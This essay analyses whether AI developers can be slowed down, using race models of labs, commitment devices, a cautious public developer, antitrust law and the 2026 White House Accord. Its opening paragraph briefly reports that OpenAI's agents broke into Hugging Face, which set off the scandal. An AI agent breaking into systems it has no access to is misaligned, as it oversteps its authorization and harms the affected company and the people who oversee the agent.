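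Employees and the public put more pressure on developers in 2026. According to the Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Rival leaders then backed Amodei's call to slow down, and at the White House the developers agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Meta pledged to use most of its compute to serve people instead of racing toward AI that improves itself. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a route to safety.

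This is some evidence that a safety commitment by one company can spread to others. It is weaker evidence that competition caused the spread, because the companies acted after a public scandal and made their agreement together at the White House. Meta's pledge also suits its interest in getting more people to use its products. A single developer would have faced the same public anger, but its employees would have had no rival to move to, and regulators would have had no other company to compare it with.

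The person who wrote Forethought's proposal for an international project has become more hesitant about it, partly because commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI do what people want. If those incentives also worked for systems more capable than their overseers, that would be a strong reason to keep several developers. But the evidence so far comes from faults that customers could see and companies could fix.

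### Which objections dispute the safety claim?

According to three of these arguments, consolidation would not reliably lower conditional doom risk. A merger might speed up the race with China, leave a fatal mistake undetected, or remove rivals that push a developer to be careful. Better evidence about how AI systems fail, and how countries and customers respond, could settle much of that disagreement.

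Someone can accept every result of the racing models and still oppose a merger because it would concentrate power. A sole developer might build a safe AGI and use it to rule. *Against racing to AGI* lists the misuse of an obedient AGI as a catastrophe separate from losing control of one. If permanent dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, the conditional doom risk should include it, and a merger might then raise that risk instead of lowering it.

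People who count lasting dictatorship separately from doom have to decide how bad each would be. In the simplified model, merging three equal firms into one lowers conditional doom risk by 10.5 percentage points. If a lasting dictatorship is half as bad as doom, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of dictatorship by less than 21 points. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 percent. On their view, even a merger that eliminated this risk would lower the chance of doom by less than 10 points, so a smaller increase in the chance of dictatorship would outweigh the benefit.

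## Can the race be slowed without merging developers?

A rule that limits every developer's speed equally could slow the race without merging them. In Gan's scenario of three labs, such a rule would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent. With two labs still racing, the probability would be 53 percent.

### One limit for everyone

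Under a common rule, no lab falls behind by slowing down, so the labs would accept another month of delay for one thirty-third of the reduction in danger that a racing lab would require.

The rule that gives 69 months allows each lab to use only 0.06 percent of its compute for capability research, or about one chip in 1,700. AI still advances because Gan assumes installed compute keeps doubling every six months, which makes it about 2,900 times larger over the 69 months. Investors might not keep paying for chips at that rate for companies that hardly train anything.

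The table compares this limit with two looser ones and shows what happens if only one lab obeys. The takeoff periods for the looser limits follow from Gan's formula.

| Limit on capability research (share of compute) | Takeoff period if all obey | Catastrophe probability if all obey | Catastrophe probability if one lab obeys | Other two labs' research share if one obeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 months | 52% | 68% | 46% |
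| 5% | 33 months | 40% | 65% | 44% |
| 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 57% | 35% |

If one of the three labs adopts the strictest limit alone, it removes nearly all of its own third of the danger. That would lower the total risk from 75 to 61 percent even if the other two ignored it. They also slow down somewhat, which lowers the risk to 57 percent. But the cautious lab finishes about four years after them, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent.

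A rule that slows every lab also needs inspectors and penalties, because a lab that secretly sped up would gain the same advantage over its rivals as it would in a race.

### Requiring more safety work

Instead of regulating speed, a government could require every lab to use a larger share of its compute for safety. In Gan's scenario, raising that share from 5 to 25 percent lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent.

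The extra spending makes safety knowledge grow about 1.6 times as fast. If the labs kept capability research at 50 percent of compute, the probability would fall to about 46 percent. But once the labs are safer, each month of delay reduces the danger by less, while the prize for coming first is as large as before. So they raise capability research to 75 percent, all the compute they have left, and lose about a quarter of the benefit of the extra spending.

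That response is probably exaggerated, because it leaves no compute for customers. Labs in the model can stop serving customers at no cost, since Gan doesn't count the revenue they earn during takeoff. Real companies need that revenue to pay for their chips.

Even with the faster race, the requirement achieves about as much as a common 10 percent limit on capability research. But it adds little to a strict limit. The probability is 4.1 percent with both and 5.8 percent with the strict limit alone.

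### Would one firm's promise slow the others?

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues list commitment devices, which let a firm bind itself in advance, among the policies that can improve welfare in some environments. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one company can convincingly promise to move more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off.

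The simplified model gives the same result. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and doom is as bad for a firm as winning is good. Two firms each choose a speed share of 22.1 percent and expect to gain 11.6. If one firm can commit to a share first, it does best by promising about 19 percent. The other then slows to 21.4 percent, because racing a more careful rival is worth more, so it would lose more by ending the race in doom. The first firm's expected gain rises to 11.9 and its rival's to 14.3.

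With five firms, a promise achieves much less. The best promise is about 24 percent, and the other four firms slow only from 27.3 to 27.1 percent. The firm that makes the promise reduces its expected loss from 9.4 to 9.3, while each rival's falls to 8.4. Most of the benefit goes to rivals, so a firm in a fragmented industry has little reason to go first.

Gan finds that when one lab holds back a little, its rivals may not slow down. Each rival becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But it can also gain more from an extra month's lead, because a head start matters most to a lab whose chance of winning is near one half. Rivals slow down only if the prize, divided by the value of a lab's existing business, is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs.

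That cutoff is 0 for two labs, 3 for three, 8 for four and 15 for five. The prize in Gan's scenario is worth three times the business, which is exactly the cutoff for three labs, so a small act of restraint by one lab doesn't change what the others do. A large one still slows them, as in the table above. With five labs and the same prize, rivals would want to speed up.

The two results probably differ because a rival's danger enters each model differently. In Gan's model, a safer rival raises a lab's expected payoff by the same percentage at every speed the lab might choose, so the choice depends only on the contest for the prize. In the simplified model, a safer rival makes it more valuable to let the race continue, which gives a firm a reason to slow down.

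One AI developer has already matched a rival's voluntary commitment. In September 2026, Anthropic committed on its own to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). But OpenAI agreed only to outside scrutiny, which required it to give up much less than matching a slowdown would have.

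### When can two rivals hold back?

The labs in Gan's model, like the firms in the simplified model, choose one speed and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time and react to each other. Fudenberg and Koh call the highest capability that is free of danger the "safety threshold". It rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

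Suppose a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm advances. If both firms slow to the threshold's speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. A leader that slows alone gives up 10 points, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits by 10 percent.

What the firms do depends on how these costs compare with the yearly hazard above the threshold, which we take to be constant:

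- If the hazard is below 5 percent, they race. Neither would stay at the threshold forever, even if the other did.
- If the hazard is between 5 and 10 percent, racing and holding back are both stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.
- If the hazard is above 10 percent, holding back is stable but constant racing isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps going.

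In the middle range, both firms prefer to hold back, and the threat of a renewed race can be enough to stop them from racing. If rival executives publicly supported a slowdown, their support could therefore matter even without a law, as long as it convinced each company that the others would join in. Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary pledges, partly because labs in Gan's model can't punish one another for breaking them.

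The firms can also get too far ahead of the threshold to be willing to stop. If the hazard is 8 percent and they discount the future at 15 percent a year, they stop and wait only if the threshold will catch up within about 2.3 years. Otherwise, both keep racing.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this game. If the threshold rose three quarters as fast as a racing firm advances, the cutoffs would fall from 5 and 10 percent to 2.5 and 5 percent, because firms would give up less growth by staying at the threshold. In Gan's model, however, labs respond to more productive safety research by moving faster.

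Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop models internally for some time before release, which lets a firm race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the example, at a hazard of 5.5 percent, the firms can sustain mutual restraint only if release follows development within about a year. At 8 percent, they can sustain it with a delay of up to about eight years. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the time a firm could race unseen.

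The game has only two firms, and each knows where the threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. AI executives disagree on both points. The percentages in the example are also low for an industry growing as fast as AI. If racing affected profits ten times as strongly, the cutoffs would be ten times as high, and the firms would hold back only if the danger were much greater.

### A cautious public developer

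Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that "cautious public entry" can help in some environments. The Harris School describes a government-sponsored project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private competitors to be more careful. It adds that Switzerland is advancing a similar model.

In the simplified model, the benefit of a public developer depends on where it gets its resources. The table starts with three equal private firms. The public developer is as large as each remaining private firm and keeps its speed share at 10 percent whatever the others do.

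| Change | Private firms' speed share | Conditional doom risk | Total doom risk within 5 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public developer | 25.0% | 25.0% | 17.8% |
| Public developer replaces one firm | 23.3% | 20.9% | 12.8% |
| Public developer takes a quarter of the existing pool | 25.2% | 23.5% | 15.4% |
| Public developer brings new resources | 25.3% | 23.5% | 17.9% |

Replacing one firm works best. It reduces risk even more than dividing the whole pool between two private firms, which leaves a total risk of 14.8 percent. The remaining private firms slow down because one of their two rivals has become less of a threat.

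When the public developer is an additional competitor, the private firms speed up very slightly. The conditional risk still falls, because a careful developer sometimes wins. But if the public developer brings new chips, AGI also comes sooner, and the total risk over five periods hardly changes.

This all depends on the public developer staying cautious. When it replaces a private firm, it wins only about 18 percent of the time, which a government might find hard to defend to taxpayers. If a later government told a public project with new resources to race like everyone else, the total risk would rise to 22.1 percent, well above the level without the project.

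### Publishing every finding

Labs could also end the contest by publishing all their capability findings immediately, the extreme case that Gan considers. Each finding then moves every lab forward, so each lab bears the full danger of its own research. The labs choose the same slow pace as they would under a common rule, even though no one limits their speed. If the contest disappeared but each lab kept its own frontier, they would use about five times as much compute for research.

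Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this. Labs usually publish after a delay, which gives them a temporary lead. With a three-month lead over two evenly matched rivals, a lab's chance of winning the prize would be about 39 percent instead of 33. Labs also keep some research private, so they still have a reason to hurry. And foreign rivals can read whatever American labs publish, a problem the model leaves out.

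Published findings could also help someone build a weapon, and nobody can take them back. Gan leaves out this danger, counting only catastrophes caused by AI that escapes its developers' control. Publishing only safety research avoids most of the problem, but it wouldn't end the race, because labs would still keep their capability discoveries to themselves.

### From open letter to White House Accord

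Employees called for slower development before their bosses did. Their July 2026 statement, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,386 signatures and urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Amodei followed on 12 September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted to give safety research and institutions time to catch up.

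On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which can't be enforced in court. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord asks each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended but didn't sign.

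The accord also doesn't mention how fast companies may go, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but the 25 percent safety requirement suggests that this would achieve only so much without a limit on speed. The accord doesn't make companies publish their audit results either, so rivals would still know little about one another's unreleased models. It therefore does little to support the kind of mutual restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe.

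### Can rivals legally agree to go slower?

Competition law treats agreements between rivals with suspicion, even when the rivals cite safety. In the US, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing automatically but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements under the "rule of reason". Gan notes that Justice Department guidance applies this test to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards.

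An agreement to share information about dangerous flaws should therefore be fairly safe legally. The closest precedent is a 2014 policy statement in which federal officials said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. But a common rule would have to limit the pace of development, the capabilities of models and the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* warns that the statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on those matters.

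A 1978 US Supreme Court case shows how antitrust law could block an agreement between AI companies to slow down. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that such competition would lead to unsafe structures. The court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. The argument for slowing the AI race rests on a similar claim, although the companies could argue that their agreement would limit a specific danger and leave them free to compete on price.

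European Union law makes a slowdown at least as difficult. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including by limiting "technical development". Companies can justify such an agreement if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition. A joint pause by all the leading developers could fail the last condition. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause would also restrict technical development, though of a technology that might endanger people rather than one that protected them.

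American AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission had already questioned the companies' sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

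Other officials thought existing law was flexible enough. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern, according to Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption. Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan before they carry it out. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreement to slow down counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

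Even public statements carry some legal risk. Nine days after Amodei's essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Similar public statements don't prove that the companies made an agreement. It also isn't obvious that a slowdown would harm subscribers, because in Gan's model a common rule moves compute from research to customers, who get better service from current models but wait longer for new ones.

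Signatories of the White House Accord promise to meet and "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Meetings about how to test models are easier to defend than meetings about when to release them. Standards could also cause problems if only the largest companies could afford to meet them.

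### Writing the limits into law

A law that limited every developer would avoid most of these problems, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another. On 30 November, Amodei called for such a law in a second essay. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. His suggestions include compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and government power to block training or releases. He also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one.

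Gan's scenario gives a rough idea of what those pauses could achieve. If four new generations of models appeared during the takeoff period, four 90-day pauses would add about a year. In the scenario, delaying every developer by that much lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Two 60-day pauses would add four months and lower it only to 66 percent. The real delay would probably be shorter, since companies could keep working with their older models during each pause.

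On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI instead proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. This is close to Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold, and it has the advantage that a company couldn't satisfy it just by waiting. It would work only if someone could measure both a model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards.

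David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs but the many firms that make small custom models couldn't. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would address much of this objection. It might still discourage new frontier developers, which would be bad for competition but, in most of the race models, good for safety.

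Ya Libnan reported no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The companies had slowed some of their own work, and Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks, but each remained free to speed up again.
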